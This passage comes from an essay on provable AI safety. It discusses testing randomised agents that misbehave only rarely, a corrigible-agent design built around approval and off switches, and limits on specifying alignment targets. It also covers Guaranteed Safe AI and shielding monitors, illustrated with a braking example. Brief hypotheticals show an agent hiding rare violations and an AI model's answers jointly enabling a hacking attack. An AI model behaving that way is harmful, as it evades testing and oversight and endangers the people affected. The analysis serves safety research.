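The claim is too strong for agents that make random choices. An agent could choose random true-or-false values for the variables of a logical formula and misbehave only if they make the formula true. The probability of a violation is then zero only if no values make the formula true. Deciding whether that is the case is NP-hard, and most researchers think no fast algorithm, even a randomised one, can solve an NP-hard problem. Repeated runs can support a weaker conclusion. If 300,000 independent runs produce no violations, we can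 be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 100,000 would produce one, as long as the test conditions match those in use.

Nayebi also proposes a design for corrigible agents. The agent's five goals, in order of priority, are to wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do its task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for failure on a higher goal. In a simplified game with one decision, Nayebi proves that the best strategy is always to wait for approval.

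When an agent makes decisions over several steps and has learned its goals only approximately, the proof gives an upper limit on the probability of failure. This limit grows quickly with the number of steps. If the agent values each step 40% as much as the one before, the limit for ten steps is more than 6,000 times the limit for one, given the same learning errors. Developers would also need reliable ways to measure truthfulness and irreversible effects, which Nayebi leaves as a problem for machine learning.

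### Is there a target to prove?

Even a perfect verifier needs a specification. Großmann argues that alignment with human values or intentions does not provide one. People disagree about values, often don't know what they want or what an action will lead to, and change their minds over time. AI systems may influence those changes.

One of Großmann's examples is an AI system that helps a pharmaceutical company improve the way two proteins bind. The work seems harmless, but later a new pathogen appears that depends on a very similar interaction, so the same knowledge could help someone cause harm. Whether the system should have helped depends on facts that nobody knew at the time. Großmann also warns against inferring misalignment from bad results, because people can describe almost any harm as unintended afterwards. A claim of alignment is testable only if someone states the target in advance.

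This is a strong objection to any claim that a system provably shares human values, but a weaker one to a specification such as "never sends customer data outside the company's network". Großmann agrees that people can specify narrow targets, for example by restricting an agent to a list of approved actions.

He also cites the complexity results and says worst-case analysis is appropriate for a general guarantee because the guarantee must hold in rare and difficult cases. But a proof about all of one system's inputs already covers the rare and difficult ones. The complexity results concern the worst system in a class, which may be nothing like the one the developers want to use.

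A narrow guarantee can leave a lot of harm possible. Großmann describes a small hacking group that cannot attack an unfamiliar system. An AI model explains the system's architecture, interprets its logs and adapts existing code. Each answer may be acceptable by itself, but together they could make the attack possible. Similar problems can arise in groups of agents. In one study he cites, organisations of several AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. A proof about each agent would not rule this out unless the specification also covered how the agents affect one another.

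### Designing systems for proof

The forum commenter who said that one can prove things about a given programmable calculator also warned that a design nobody can prove correct may be a mess, and that trained neural networks are a mess by definition. The evidence partly supports this. Irregular weights weakened the guarantees that researchers could prove about even very small transformers. But the ACAS Xu networks are also trained, and several tools can settle every standard check on them. These networks are small and have precisely stated properties.

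Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that developers should design powerful AI from the start to provably meet requirements written by humans, and that AI would soon make the necessary proofs feasible. AI has since become much better at writing proofs about conventional programs with precise specifications, such as the zlib library, but researchers still can't prove similar things about a large trained network.

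In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach called Guaranteed Safe AI. As Großmann describes it, the approach combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier to produce quantitative guarantees. Suppose the specification is that a car travelling at 20 metres per second can stop within 30 metres. If the world model assumes that the coefficient of friction between tyres and road is at least 0.7, the stopping distance in metres is at most

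20² / (2 × 0.7 × 9.8) ≈ 29

so the car meets the specification. On ice, with a coefficient of 0.1, it would need about 204 metres. The proof would still be correct, but it would not apply to that road.

Großmann objects that the guarantee depends on the specification and the world model, and that an accurate world model is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment. Engineers can measure the friction of a road, but nobody has a comparably reliable model of how a society will respond to political advice from millions of AI systems.

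Some designs remove the need to prove anything about the trained network. Gumbau Mezquita discusses shielding, in which a simple monitor restricts what an agent can do. In the car, a neural network could drive while a small verified program monitored the distance to any stationary obstacle ahead. If the program checks ten times a second, the car moves at most 2 metres between checks, so the program has to brake as soon as the distance is 32 metres or less. The car then always stops in time if the friction is high enough, the speed never exceeds 20 metres per second, the brakes respond at once and the sensor detects every obstacle at least 32 metres away.

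This proof covers every network that might drive the car, whatever its weights, just as the proofs about seL4 cover every user program. But if the car uses a second network to recognise obstacles in camera images, the guarantee depends on that network, and nobody has a formula that defines which images contain an obstacle.
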